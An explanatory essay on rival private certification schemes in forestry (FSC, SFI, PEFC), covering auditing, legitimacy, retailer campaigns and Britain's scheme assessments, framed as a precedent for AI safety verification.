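# Rival Certification Schemes in Forestry and Fisheries as a Precedent for AI Safety Verifiers

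## How private certification works and how schemes gain acceptance

Private certification regulates an industry without a government regulator. A private organisation writes rules for good practice, outside auditors check producers against those rules, and producers who pass may put a label on what they sell. The best-known such organisation in forestry is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups and their allies set up in 1993. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) later applied the same model to fisheries. Both now have rivals, which raises the question of what stops producers from choosing the least demanding scheme.

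The question now matters for AI too, because in 2026 US states began approving private bodies to verify the safety of AI systems. Private certification in forestry and fisheries began about thirty years earlier.

### One certificate, from forest to shop

A timber company that wants to sell its wood under the FSC label must meet FSC's standard, a written list of requirements. FSC is a scheme, meaning a private programme that owns a standard, sets the rules for auditing against it and usually licenses a label. *Social and Political Dimensions of Forest Certification* (Meidinger, Elliott and Oesten, 2002) described how FSC worked in its first decade. FSC's standard started from ten principles, on matters including legal compliance, land tenure, indigenous rights, workers' welfare and biodiversity, and national or regional groups filled in the detail for local forests. Membership was closed to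 government bodies. The members held final authority and voted in three chambers of equal weight, one environmental, one social and one economic.

The company applies to an auditor, a separate firm called a certification body, rather than to FSC itself. The two usually begin by informally discussing what the company would have to change. They then agree on a budget and a contract. A team from several disciplines visits the forest, consults local people and drafts a report, which two or three independent specialists review. The auditor can approve the company outright, approve it on condition that it fixes certain faults by a deadline, withhold approval until it meets a precondition, or refuse. A certificate lasts five years, with yearly follow-up audits.

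An accreditation body approves and supervises the auditors, and can suspend them. FSC at first accredited auditors itself, with few staff. Since 2005 it has relied on Assurance Services International (ASI), which works for FSC under contract and also accredits fishery auditors, as MSC's *Certification bodies* page shows. According to FSC (2026), ASI suspended one auditor in December 2024 after finding evidence of "ghost audits", which took place only on paper.

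If a sawmill mixes logs from certified forests with others, shoppers can't tell which wood is certified. Firms that process or trade the wood therefore need their own certificates for chain of custody, the tracking of a product from source to shop. Schemes do allow some mixing. In 2002 the Pan European Forest Certification Council (PEFC), a rival to FSC that forest owners launched in 1999, had two wordings for its label. Wood that firms had kept physically separate from uncertified wood could carry the words "from sustainably managed forests". If stock records tied at least 70 per cent of the wood to certified forests, the label read "promoting sustainable forest management".

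The money comes mostly from the producer. The timber company pays the auditor, and the auditor pays FSC an annual fee, which FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* policy describes as support for the system's core operations. The amount for processors and traders depends on their turnover in forest products, as one auditor's *Self-Declaration Form* shows. When FSC (2025) announced a 5.7 per cent rise from January 2026, it asked auditors to adjust their prices and tell their clients, so producers can expect to bear the cost. In 2002, however, FSC still got most of its income from foundations and environmental organisations, and perhaps a sixth from membership and certification.

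Auditors check firms for the benefit of shoppers, but shoppers neither choose nor pay them. Meidinger and colleagues noted that even the most rigorous schemes face doubts about their credibility because auditors are paid by the firms they judge.

### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

Economists call a product a credence good when it has a quality that the buyer cannot verify even after buying and using it. A customer can see whether a plank is straight and will learn in time whether it rots, but cannot tell from the plank how the loggers treated the stream beside the tree, and has to take somebody's word for that.

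Many certified products differ from timber in who is harmed when standards slip. The National Research Council's *The Landscape of Certification Schemes* (2010) contrasts sustainability labels with the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical appliances, which has near-universal acceptance in the United States. An unsafe appliance harms its buyer, whereas bad logging harms a distant ecosystem or people not yet born. Buyers of certified wood therefore have little personal reason to seek the information they lack. A lax electrical mark would lead to fires and complaints, but customers of a lax forest label would be as satisfied as before, which makes it easier for a lenient scheme to compete.

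Auditors know more than shoppers, but they cannot certify sustainability in a strict sense either. According to Meidinger and colleagues, FSC held that nobody yet knew which forest practices are sustainable, so it could certify only that a forest is "well" managed. McDermott (2011), in *Trust, legitimacy and power in forest certification*, observes that "certification" comes from making certain, though the practice has more to do with trust.

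### Results on the ground or a management system

Standards also differ in what auditors examine. A results-based standard (the literature often says "performance-based") sets conditions that must hold in the forest or among the people who work there, which the auditor can verify by counting. It might require a given mix of tree species and ages over some period, or fewer than a given number of serious accidents.

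A system-based standard concerns the company's internal organisation. The model is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. A company following it identifies its environmental effects, plans how to improve them, assigns responsibility for the plan and keeps revising it. The auditor checks that the company has this system and uses it. Defenders of this approach reasonably argue that forests vary and knowledge changes, so a firm that does its own planning may do better than one that follows fixed rules written elsewhere.

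The firm also sets its own starting point, as the National Research Council notes. Two companies with very different forests can both pass. This makes it hard to judge a system-based standard's stringency, meaning how much it demands beyond what producers would do anyway. For example, Lawson and Cashore's *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* reports that most large forest companies in the Maritime provinces of eastern Canada passed over FSC and chose certification under ISO 14001, which contains no rules about forest management.

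Real schemes mix the two approaches. FSC leans towards results, while the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American timber industry created, relied more on management systems in its early years. The mix varied by country under PEFC, although wood from Britain, Sweden, France and Germany could all carry the same logo. In 2002 the British and Swedish standards included specific results, whereas the French and German ones concentrated on management systems and relied on national and local law.

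### Where a private scheme gets its authority

No regulator orders the timber company in this example to seek a certificate. The political scientist Benjamin Cashore calls arrangements like FSC non-state market-driven governance, meaning rule-making whose authority comes from buyers and supply chains rather than from government. His chapter in Meidinger and colleagues' book lists four features of such governance. Purchasers further down the supply chain demand the products the scheme covers. The state does not use its sovereign power to require compliance. Outside groups evaluate the scheme and grant it authority by accepting it. Finally, somebody verifies that producers comply, which distinguishes a certification scheme from a company's unaudited promise to behave well.

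Steven Bernstein and Cashore, in a chapter of Kirton and Trebilcock's *Hard Choices, Soft Law*, treat the state as an interested party that can help or hinder a scheme without owning it. More importantly, those who grant a scheme authority can take it back. JD Irving, a family-owned forest company based in New Brunswick, backed FSC early in both the Maritimes and the northeastern United States. It then felt shut out of the talks over the Maritimes standard and withdrew there, but stayed with FSC in the United States. A company cannot leave a government regulator in this way without moving its operations.

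A voluntary scheme therefore depends on legitimacy, which means that the groups whose support it needs accept it as an appropriate rule-maker. Cashore borrowed the sociologist Mark Suchman's division of legitimacy into three kinds.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest: an audience accepts the scheme because it gets something out of it. Irving is a good example. Lawson and Cashore report that the company wanted to lead in a separate market for certified wood, that its American customer Home Depot influenced its thinking, and that it hoped to answer critics of its forestry by adopting the very standard most environmental groups supported. (They also think the company had motives beyond market pressure, since its first contact with Home Depot on the subject came in 1993, six years before the retailer committed itself to buying FSC wood.)

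Moral legitimacy rests on the belief that the scheme is right. Environmental groups do not sell timber or earn a premium from a label, so their support for FSC is mainly moral, and they attach conditions of principle to it. For example, the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, joined others in pressing FSC not to certify any US national forest, because they feared that certificates would open the land to logging and weaken the public rules that already protected it.

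Cognitive legitimacy is the deepest kind, in which people take the scheme for granted and find it hard to imagine doing without it. Forest certification had not reached that point in 2002, when Meidinger and colleagues wrote that it was not yet a customary practice. The nearest forestry example is perhaps European landowners' change of mind. Many first denied that their forests needed certifying, citing their laws and traditions as proof. Under continued pressure, they dropped that argument and created PEFC. After that, they more or less accepted that some scheme would certify them and disputed which one it should be.

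Suchman thought that, of the three kinds of support, pragmatic support fades fastest and cognitive support lasts longest. Cashore was less sure, and suggested that durability may depend more on who gives the support than on its kind. He left open whether a scheme must win pragmatic support before it can gain the others.

This theory partly explains why the easiest scheme does not automatically win. Producers may prefer it, but a cheap certificate is of little use to them if retailers reject it or campaigners keep picketing the shops. Each scheme also has what Cashore calls a core audience: environmental and social groups for FSC, and companies and landowners for its competitors. It has to win over the other side without losing its own. If FSC relaxes its rules to attract companies, it risks losing the supporters who made its label valuable.

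That restraint works unevenly. Cashore and his collaborators found considerable company support for FSC in British Columbia, while just south of the border almost all the major companies stood by SFI. To explain the difference, they looked to each region's place in the world economy, how its government had handled earlier forest conflicts, and the structure of its forest industry, none of which measures which standard is better. Rivals can also weaken a scheme that has already won acceptance. *Challenges to Legitimacy at the Forest Stewardship Council* counts alternative certification schemes among the threats to FSC's pragmatic and moral legitimacy. Bernstein and Cashore also concede that a scheme can be legitimate without doing much for forests.

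### Two kinds of competition

People who worry about competition in certification often have two different contests in mind without separating them.

One kind of competition is between schemes with different standards, such as FSC and SFI, where a producer chooses whose rules to follow. Virginia Haufler, another contributor to Meidinger and colleagues' book, described companies "forum-shopping" for the least costly certification that would still bring them consumer support. That support matters as much as the cost, because a cheap label is no bargain if no customer respects it. Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2003), in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry*, call the contest a competition for policy-making authority, which is apt because the winner defines good forestry.

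Auditors who apply the same standard also compete with each other. A company that has chosen FSC still has to pick an audit firm, and the number of firms has grown. FSC had six accredited auditors for several years and almost a dozen by 2002, and ASI accredited six new ones in 2025 alone. Auditors can compete on price, speed or expertise, but also on leniency. No standard foresees every situation, so auditors have to interpret what it requires in particular forests, and a firm can please its clients by interpreting it generously.

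An audit firm may work with rival schemes while competing with other auditors for clients. NSF, for example, offers combined SFI and FSC audits, the FSC part in association with Soil Association Certification. It can therefore keep a client who switches between the two schemes, but it loses work when a client switches to another auditor.

Accreditation deals with lax auditors, and ASI can suspend a firm that cuts corners on an FSC audit. ASI has no such power over a rival scheme with an easier standard, so the pressure has to come from buyers, governments and campaigners who prefer one label to another. The two contests overlap in one respect, because each scheme writes its own auditing rules and can make those easy as well. In PEFC's early years, auditors issued a number of certificates without visiting the forest, on the assumption that European forestry would generally meet the standard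 and that later visits would catch any exceptions.

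## The Forest Stewardship Council and the timber industry's rival programme in the United States

### From boycotts to a label

In the late 1980s European consumers boycotted tropical timber, hoping that lower demand would slow deforestation. The Forest History Society's *Forest Management Certification* (2016) calls the boycott a "blunt instrument" because it hurt companies that logged responsibly as much as those that did not. The boycott therefore gave companies no incentive to log more responsibly.

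Governments failed to agree on a global forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Environmental groups, retailers and social organisations set up FSC without governments in 1993. Lawson and Cashore describe the boycott as a stick to which FSC added a carrot, since a company that met the standard could expect campaigners to help sell its wood.

FSC's founders needed loggers and their critics to accept the same rule-maker. If every member had simply had one vote, control would have gone to whichever side recruited more members. FSC instead gives its economic, social and environmental chambers a third of the votes each, however many members they have. If the economic chamber had six times as many members as the social one, each economic member's vote would count a sixth as much as a social member's. Each chamber splits its third equally between members from developed and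 developing countries, which makes six blocs with a sixth of the votes each. No chamber has a majority, so even a united one needs allies in another.

These safeguards apply to FSC's international decisions. Regional groups write the detailed rules, and these groups have not always worked as smoothly. Participants in the northeastern United States agreed early in the process on clear rules for making decisions. Those in the Canadian Maritimes relied on consensus and had few procedures to use when it failed, which helps explain why JD Irving withdrew there.

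### The industry writes its own code

The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA) is the trade association of the US forest industry. In the 1990s its members owned about 90 per cent of the country's industrial timberland and made 84 per cent of its paper. The association began work on a strategic plan in May 1993 and adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in October 1994, to be put into practice in 1995.

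AF&PA's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999) gives two purposes for the programme. The main one was to measurably improve the health and growth of private forests. The second was to "improve the public policy climate" for forestry, which presumably meant preventing new regulation. Lawmakers were therefore an early audience, and by about 2000 AF&PA could list nine state legislatures that had passed resolutions supporting SFI.

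The first version of the industry's programme had five principles and 12 guidelines, covering matters such as prompt replanting and water quality (Barneycastle, 2001, *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative of the American Forest & Paper Association*). BuildingGreen considered the text a real compromise (*Forest Products Industry Stretches for Sustainability*, 1995). The guidelines called for protection of streamside land, wildlife habitat and special sites, but expressly accepted herbicides, fertilisers and other forest chemicals.

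AF&PA did enforce participation. In 1996 it made SFI a condition of membership and expelled 15 companies, and ten more resigned, citing SFI as a reason. That was a serious step for a trade association that depends on its members' dues. It is less clear that expulsion depended much on how a company logged. IATP, an advocacy group, objected in an undated comparison, *FSC vs SFI Certification at a Glance*, that companies only had to report progress in each category to stay in. Inspections in the forest were optional, AF&PA had written the standard alone, and it published only combined figures for the whole industry.

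From the beginning, SFI had an External Review Panel that checked AF&PA's annual progress reports. Its 18 members now come from conservation groups, universities, professional bodies and government. According to Sampson's *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, the panel at first concentrated on how AF&PA's staff analysed the companies' data, and only later on whether the data were accurate. To verify this, a monitoring project that began in 1999 sent foresters on more than 50 field reviews over three years. The panel could not set SFI's rules, and SFI had no product label for shoppers to look for.

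The early SFI had pragmatic legitimacy, as the previous section used the term, with its own members, because it gave them a shared answer to their critics at modest cost. It offered retailers little, and environmental groups saw no principled reason to accept it.

### The campaign against Home Depot

AF&PA opened the programme to non-members in 1998 and, that November, added a voluntary verification process. A company could choose an independent auditor, a customer or its own staff to do the checking. According to SFI, independent auditors had certified only 700,000 acres by the end of 1998, when companies had enrolled more than 50 million.

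Protests soon gave retailers reason to want more than that. In October 1998 environmental groups began protesting against Home Depot, the world's largest home-improvement chain. The company had broken a promise made the year before to stop selling old-growth wood, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*. Activists picketed 150 stores, and some abseiled from the roofs or chained themselves to piles of timber, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*. Rainforest Action Network, which led the campaign, counted more than 250,000 faxes, calls, emails and letters to the company.

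Home Depot gave in to the campaigners on 26 August 1999. It promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to "give preference to 'certified' wood". The pledge did not name a scheme, but many people took it to mean FSC, the only scheme the campaigners supported. Pollon's *The War over Eco-Certified Wood* describes it as a preference for FSC wood. A year later, its rival Lowe's was more explicit, announcing that FSC was "currently" its preferred system and would have priority over others.

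A later version of Home Depot's *Wood Purchasing Policy* gives preference to wood from "third-party certified, well-managed forests". This loose wording mattered to SFI because an SFI forest could meet it if an independent auditor had checked the forest. At Home Depot, SFI only had to resemble FSC closely enough for a buyer to treat both as certified, but optional self-checks were not enough to achieve that.

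A retailer's support is pragmatic, because the retailer wants enough wood at a good price and no protests outside its stores. But a retailer could safely accept SFI only if campaigners, or at least some respected conservation groups, accepted it too. To keep its customers, the industry therefore had to seek moral legitimacy from people who didn't buy timber.

### SFI separates from the trade association

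AF&PA announced a multi-stakeholder board for SFI in 2000, according to a press release cited by Cashore and colleagues. The new Sustainable Forestry Board took charge of the standard and the certification procedures in 2001. Conservation organisations held a third of its 15 seats, academics and other professionals a third, and industry leaders the rest. The board separated legally from AF&PA in January 2002. Sampson, whose account is otherwise favourable, says this was because market research had found that running SFI from inside the trade association limited its credibility.

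SFI still did not require an independent audit, but companies that had one now had to publish a summary of the findings, and lead auditors needed formal qualifications. By 2002 SFI also had a product label, which companies could use only if they accepted annual follow-up audits. The board began requiring companies to plan how to protect known sites with critically imperilled species. Auditors were on course to have certified 34 million hectares by the end of 2002, about three-quarters of the land in the programme.

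The new board resembled FSC's chambers, with an important difference. It reserved no seats for Indigenous peoples or workers, the groups that FSC's social chamber represents. (SFI has since moved closer to FSC on this point, and its present board of 18 gives a third of the seats to Indigenous and social interests.)

Lawson and Cashore thought the reforms had raised SFI's standing with leading retailers and with some conservation groups that had at first backed only FSC. The Nature Conservancy, a large land-conservation organisation, took a seat on the board in 2001. SFI already had support from hunting and wildlife groups such as Ducks Unlimited and the National Wild Turkey Federation.

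The campaigning groups did not change their view. In 2001 Home Depot, FSC and AF&PA jointly sponsored a comparison of the schemes by the Meridian Institute, a mediation firm, with a panel of ten forestry experts. The study was done on paper, without visits to forests, and deliberately named no winner. Pro Builder's *Study Reveals Certification Superiority of Forest Stewardship Council* (2001) nevertheless concluded from the results that SFI fell far short. According to BuildingGreen's *Fern Evaluation of Forest Certification Programs*, Fern, a European campaign group, judged SFI and two other industry-backed schemes on nine basic requirements, and each failed most of them. When Environmental Building News later suggested that the schemes were becoming so similar that the choice might not matter, a group of environmental organisations wrote to its publisher, BuildingGreen, to disagree. They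 conceded that SFI had improved, but still considered FSC the only credible label.

SFI next promoted itself to the public. Pollon reports that its revenue rose from about $625,000 in 2006 to more than $5.5 million in 2007, of which $3.2 million was dues from forestry companies. It hired a new chief executive, Kathy Abusow, and a public relations firm, and bought full-page magazine advertisements. AF&PA still provided contract services to SFI that year, so the 2002 separation had not ended their relationship.

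Abusow avoided comparisons with FSC. She told Pollon that most large customers were happy to reward the tenth of the world's forests that had any certificate, but did not want to work out which scheme was the "A+" student and which the "A-". She was seeking something like cognitive legitimacy. If buyers see certification as something a forest either has or lacks, they stop caring about the dispute over standards, and the larger and cheaper scheme benefits. This worked on some buyers, including Tropicana and 3M, which adopted SFI certification for cartons and Post-it Notes in 2008. RONA, a Canadian hardware chain, agreed to stock SFI products but still preferred FSC. The Nature Conservancy left SFI's board in 2007 and joined FSC's environmental chamber, and its director of certification said that it "would have liked to see more improvement".

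### Why companies and landowners preferred SFI

The retailer campaigns frightened the forest companies, but most US companies responded by joining SFI. Using data on individual firms, Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy* that companies wanted to keep control over the rules they worked under, and that years of hostile relations with environmental groups made them unwilling to give it up. On this view the pressure partly defeated itself, because it convinced companies that they needed a certificate but should not get it from the environmental groups picketing their customers.

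Cashore, Auld and Newsom's regional comparisons also point to the structure of the industry, and the American case fits. One association represented nearly all the industrial timberland and had made SFI compulsory for its members, so a large company that wanted an FSC certificate would usually have had to hold it alongside SFI. A few companies did this to stand out. Lawson and Cashore argue that once SFI had become normal, a company that wanted to be seen as a leader had to turn to FSC, the stricter scheme.

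But industrial companies own only a small part of American forests. Most of the commercial forest belongs to families and other private owners without mills. For *Forest Certification in the Heart of Dixie*, Newsom, Cashore and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,960 of these owners in 14 randomly chosen Alabama counties in the autumn of 2000 and got 464 usable replies. About 78 per cent had never heard of forest certification or were not sure whether they had. After reading an explanation, half called it "just an additional layer of regulation".

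The survey also asked owners what it would take for them to seriously consider certifying. Two-thirds said they would need to believe it was the right thing to do. Half said it would have to be free, 44 per cent wanted a say in making the rules, and only a third required a higher price for their wood. Owners trusted landowner associations, professional foresters and the state government most, and non-governmental organisations and auditing firms least.

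These answers suit SFI much better than FSC, which environmental groups support and which requires an audit by an outside firm. But the evidence is indirect, because the questions concerned certification in general rather than a choice between the two schemes. Only a quarter of the owners replied, and all of them were in one southern state. SARE's *Certified Forests*, a separate project in Louisiana and Mississippi, came closer to addressing that choice. Landowners there also worried about cost, and they preferred the American Tree Farm System, an older programme for small private forests, to both FSC and SFI.

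SFI's mutual recognition agreement with the Tree Farm System, made in 2000, is central to its case. Sampson points out that some 10 million individual owners supply 59 per cent of US timber. Few of them will pay for an audit of a small wood that they may log once in a generation, so SFI tries to reach them through the mills. A participating mill must promote replanting and good logging practice among its suppliers and monitor the results, even on land it does not control. SFI companies processed about half of the country's solid wood products and 85 per cent of its pulp and paper. The share of their wood that came from trained loggers rose from 34 per cent in 1995 to 94 per cent in 2002.

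This argument about coverage is reasonable, since an exacting standard that most owners ignore may do less good than a mild one that reaches nearly every logger. But the figures count loggers who took a course and don't show that they log differently. FSC also addressed cost by offering group certificates, which let small owners share an audit, and 58 per cent of the Alabama respondents who gave an opinion thought that certifying together made sense if it saved money. Even so, in the southern states, where small private owners are so important, only 19 per cent of the forest has a certificate from any scheme, according to Clemson University's *Basics of Forest Certification*.

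### How the two standards differ now

Entine, a commentator sympathetic to SFI, argued in about 2013 that the remaining differences between FSC and SFI were "slight and mostly ideological". He cited a United Nations body that had found the largest schemes to have much the same structural requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* also calls the two very similar in many regards, and notes that both bring environmental, social and economic interests into their negotiations. Both judgements are mainly about how the schemes are organised, and the standards differ more than the organisation does.

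Both programmes allow clearcutting, the felling of all or nearly all the trees on a site. SFI's standard limits the average clearcut to 120 acres (49 hectares), with exceptions for matters such as forest health. By AF&PA's own figures, the average clearcut on participants' land was between 57 and 66 acres from 1995 to 1998. The limit is about twice the average size the companies were already cutting, so by that measure it is not very strict. FSC sets its limits by region, and its 2010 standard for the United States limited the average clearcut on the Pacific coast to 40 acres.

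The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) both allow some pesticides. JD Irving won its first FSC certificate in 1998 without giving up clearcuts or chemical spraying. FSC lists pesticides that companies may not use, or may use only under conditions, while SFI mostly asks companies to minimise pesticide use and leaves more of the choice to the forester.

The schemes differ most on converting natural forest into plantations. FSC originally refused to certify plantations on land converted after November 1994. Countries such as Indonesia resented this rule because richer countries had cleared their own forests long before. In 2023 FSC moved the cut-off to the end of 2020, on condition that those responsible for earlier conversion repair some of the damage. SFI has no comparable cut-off date and allows a company to replace one type of forest with another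 if an assessment justifies the change.

FSC requires free, prior and informed consent from Indigenous communities, so a community can refuse logging that affects its rights. SFI requires a written policy that respects Indigenous rights and a programme for communicating with affected communities, but does not give them a veto.

In 2008 Tembec moved a large area of forest in British Columbia from SFI to FSC. Under FSC it had to consult First Nations, trappers and outfitters more widely, map forests of high conservation value, leave more trees along streams and study what the forest had looked like before industrial logging. One of its managers told Pollon that a company following the province's regulations was already "pretty darn close to meeting SFI". Another manager called FSC the most expensive standard "by a fairly wide margin". Tembec's wood did not fetch a correspondingly higher price,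 but the certificate helped it keep customers such as Home Depot and Lowe's when trade was slow. SFI may add more to legal requirements in places with weaker rules than those British Columbia applies to logging on its public land.

### Certified area and greenwashing complaints

SFI has certified more land in North America than FSC. The figures in the table are in millions of hectares and come from *Forest Certification Update 2021* (Fernholz, Bowyer and colleagues, 2021).

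| | 2004 | 2010 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFI (US and Canada) | 37 | 73 | 101 | 152 |
| FSC (US and Canada) | 12 | 49 | 66 | 68 |
| FSC (worldwide) | 51 | 122 | 180 | 222 |

Some forests hold both certificates, so the rows overlap. FSC's certified area kept pace with SFI's until 2014 and then stalled. Fernholz and colleagues attribute the stall largely to Canada, where companies let certificates lapse amid disputes over northern forests and caribou habitat and after FSC revised its national standard. They credit SFI's growth to its work with Indigenous communities and state forests. FSC's worldwide total for 2020 also included 56 million hectares in Russia, where FSC suspended trade in certified wood in 2022.

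SFI's area was still just over 150 million hectares in April 2026, according to Corporate Knights' *Canada's biggest sustainable forest label has a clear-cutting problem*, and 76 per cent of it was in Canada. This seems at odds with the argument about small American landowners. Most Canadian forest is public land in large blocks, where one audit can cover an enormous area. SFI reaches small owners mainly through its rules for mills, and these totals do not include the land it reaches that way.

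Critics in the United States have mostly targeted the companies that use SFI's label. Entine reports that the campaign group ForestEthics called SFI a "greenwashing scam" and by about 2013 had persuaded at least 21 well-known brands, including Office Depot and Kimberly-Clark, to agree to phase out the label.

In November 2022 the law charity Ecojustice filed a complaint against SFI with Canada's Competition Bureau, a government agency that polices misleading advertising, on behalf of eight environmental groups, and the Bureau opened an inquiry. The complainants want SFI to stop describing its certification as sustainable, publish a correction and pay a fine of C$10 million. They mainly argue that the standard requires companies to have programmes but not to achieve results. Peter Wood, a forestry academic who signed the complaint, gives the example of endangered species, for which a company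 needs a programme that "addresses" their protection but nobody has to show that it works.

SFI replies that the complaint has no merit, that a method is not misleading just because experts disagree about it, and that independent auditors refuse certificates to companies that fall short. The complainants said that they had never seen SFI certification refused or withdrawn. SFI answered that companies had given up 19 certificates between January 2022 and June 2024 because they could not meet new requirements. If so, some companies cannot meet the standard, but this does not show whether those that remain certified manage their forests sustainably. In April 2026, more than three years after the complaint, the Bureau had not announced a decision and would not discuss the case.

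## How governments and building standards chose between forest schemes

Canada's Competition Bureau is considering whether SFI may call its certification sustainable. Governments had to decide much earlier how much to rely on SFI certificates when buying timber, and green building programmes had to decide the same when awarding credits. By then SFI had joined an international organisation that could vouch for it.

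### PEFC and its national schemes

PEFC began in 1999 as a European council, intended particularly for small forest owners. In 2004 it began to endorse national standards from other continents and changed its name to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, according to *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification* (2022). FSC starts from international principles, while under PEFC a national body writes its own standard and submits it for endorsement. According to TTJ, a British timber trade journal, an independent assessor then compares the standard with PEFC's requirements, the public can comment, and a panel of experts reviews the result.

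SFI joined PEFC in 2001 and won its endorsement in 2005, the same year as the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), which runs its own forest scheme. The American Tree Farm System followed in 2008. Fernholz and colleagues credit these three schemes with PEFC's growth. PEFC had certified about as much forest as FSC in 2004, but by 2010 it had 220 million hectares, almost twice FSC's total.

PEFC endorsement gives a national scheme a reputation abroad that it would struggle to earn alone. A purchasing office in London that accepts PEFC can buy certified wood from Slovenia, Gabon and Canada without studying each country's forest rules. Campaigners distrust the arrangement, partly because most of PEFC's international stakeholder members are forest companies and trade associations, though they also include a global union federation and a community forestry group.

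At the end of 2025, the schemes that PEFC endorses covered 296 million hectares, according to PEFC (2026), and SFI accounted for 145 million of them, or nearly half. FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 171 million hectares for FSC. Adding the two totals would count some forests twice. FSC and PEFC jointly estimated that about 95 million hectares had both certificates in mid-2020, according to BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC*.

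The area certified under both schemes is probably smaller now. *Indicator 15.2.1*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, puts all certified forest at 397 million hectares in 2024. For that year, PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025) reports 297 million hectares and FSC UK's *Facts and figures* (2025) reports 163 million, which implies roughly 60 million hectares had both certifications. Both schemes had large certified areas in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine, so the suspensions that followed may explain much of the fall.

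A forest owner with two certificates has to meet two sets of requirements on the same land. Kim Carstensen, then head of FSC, said in 2016 that owners often held two because different customers demanded different labels. A buyer who accepts only one scheme therefore burdens producers who hold the other certificate. Accepting both removes that burden, but it also removes a reason for producers to choose the stricter scheme.

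### Britain's assessment of five schemes

The British government announced in July 2000 that it would seek legal and sustainable timber for its own use. According to TTJ, Greenpeace had embarrassed ministers by campaigning against illegally sourced wood in public contracts. The policy made legality a condition of every contract and favoured bids that also offered sustainable wood. Most suppliers would use a certificate as evidence, so officials had to decide which certificates proved legality, sustainability or both.

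European law allowed public buyers to use the criteria behind a label such as FSC, but not to require the label itself. *Public Procurement and Forest Certification* (Mechel, Meyer-Ohlendorf and colleagues, 2006) explains that under trade rules, a public tender that names a trademark must add "or equivalent". A government that wanted to prefer some schemes therefore needed a test that any scheme could in principle pass.

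The government hired two consultancies, ProForest and ERM, to write the test and apply it for a new advisory service, the Central Point of Expertise on Timber (CPET). According to TTJ's *Expert advice*, the two firms consulted several departments, the Timber Trade Federation, the conservation organisation WWF and the five schemes under assessment. The test had 26 criteria, covering the content of the forest standard, how the scheme had written it, how auditors worked and how the scheme tracked wood through the supply chain.

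The consultants gave a scheme 0 for each criterion it had not adequately addressed, 1 for each it had partially addressed and 2 for each it had acceptably addressed. A scheme counted as proof of legality if it scored at least 1 on every criterion concerning legality. To count as proof of sustainability, it needed at least 1 on every relevant criterion and 75 per cent of the maximum score. Since 75 per cent is an average of 1.5 per criterion, a scheme could pass the sustainability test even if it addressed half the criteria only partially.

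Defra, the environment ministry, announced the results on 9 November 2004. The table also gives the later verdicts.

| Scheme | Verdict in November 2004 | What it lacked | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Legal and sustainable | Nothing needed to pass | Unchanged |
| CSA | Legal and sustainable | Nothing needed to pass | Unchanged |
| SFI | Legal only | A label showing how much of a product came from certified forest | Sustainable from August 2005 |
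| PEFC | Legal only | Wide enough participation in writing standards; consultation and public information during certification | Sustainable on probation from August 2005, confirmed in December 2006 |
| Malaysian Timber Certification Council | Legal only | Wide enough participation in writing standards | Still legal only in December 2006 |

SFI's forest standard had passed, but the government required at least 70 per cent of a product to come from certified or recycled sources, and SFI's tracking system did not report the percentage. SFI had to improve its labelling to satisfy the government, but loggers did not have to change their practices.

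Elliot Morley, the environment minister, told the three failed schemes that they were "very close" and gave them six months before departments began distinguishing between schemes. SFI and PEFC asked for a reassessment in April 2005. SFI had introduced a system for tracking the percentage. PEFC now required more transparency and wider participation. Its national members had yet to apply the new rules, so the government accepted it on probation, as Bond reported for the environmental news service edie. Morley welcomed having four acceptable schemes because it would bring more competitive bids, which is a sensible aim for a purchaser but has little to do with which scheme protects forests best.

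Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth responded on 11 August 2005 with a joint statement, *UK Government Makes "Clear Cut" Decision on Timber*, accusing the government of weakening its standards. In the full statement, which IATP republished, they objected that the assessors had looked only at documents and had left out the rights of forest peoples. They also pointed out that SFI's new percentage label was not yet in use.

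Britain's environment department, Defra, admitted in 2004 that nobody had assessed the results of certification in the forest. It also said that procurement law obliged it to omit social issues from its contract definition. Denmark read the law differently and included them, according to Mechel and colleagues. Britain eventually included them too, and its 2010 assessment added six criteria, including ones on land rights and working conditions.

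Critics on the industry's side also had a good argument. TTJ accepted that PEFC had probably deserved to fail under the 2004 criteria but thought FSC should have failed too. FSC had issued certificates in 61 countries but had approved national standards in only nine. Elsewhere, its auditors adapted the international principles themselves after a quick local consultation. If PEFC failed because too few groups had helped write its standards, it is hard to see why these adapted standards should pass. TTJ suggested accepting FSC wood as sustainable only where a national standard existed.

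The criteria did not settle the argument about SFI either. By August 2006 the government's assessment gave SFI a higher overall score than FSC, according to Roberts (2006), *U.K. Homes Rating System Recognizes FSC, SFI*. That December the campaigners published *UK government decision undermines its own timber policy* (2006), citing a study by WWF and the campaign group Fern that had used the same criteria. The study found that SFI should have failed at least two of the 26 criteria and deserved lower scores on 15. For example, the campaigners said that SFI let companies replace rare ecosystems with single-species plantations, which they thought incompatible with the biodiversity criterion.

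WWF and Fern supported FSC, so their scoring was not neutral. The government's consultants had no such allegiance, but they judged only the schemes' documents and what the schemes told them. Such a wide gap in scores suggests that the results depend heavily on who does the scoring, even when everyone agrees on the criteria.

The British government got PEFC to change its endorsement process. According to TTJ, while PEFC was on probation it made its panel of experts a compulsory part of endorsement rather than an optional one. It is less clear that British pressure changed what PEFC required in the forest. PEFC tightened its international standard at about the time of the 2010 assessment, with new limits on hazardous chemicals and on converting forest to plantations, but it had already passed that assessment under the old version.

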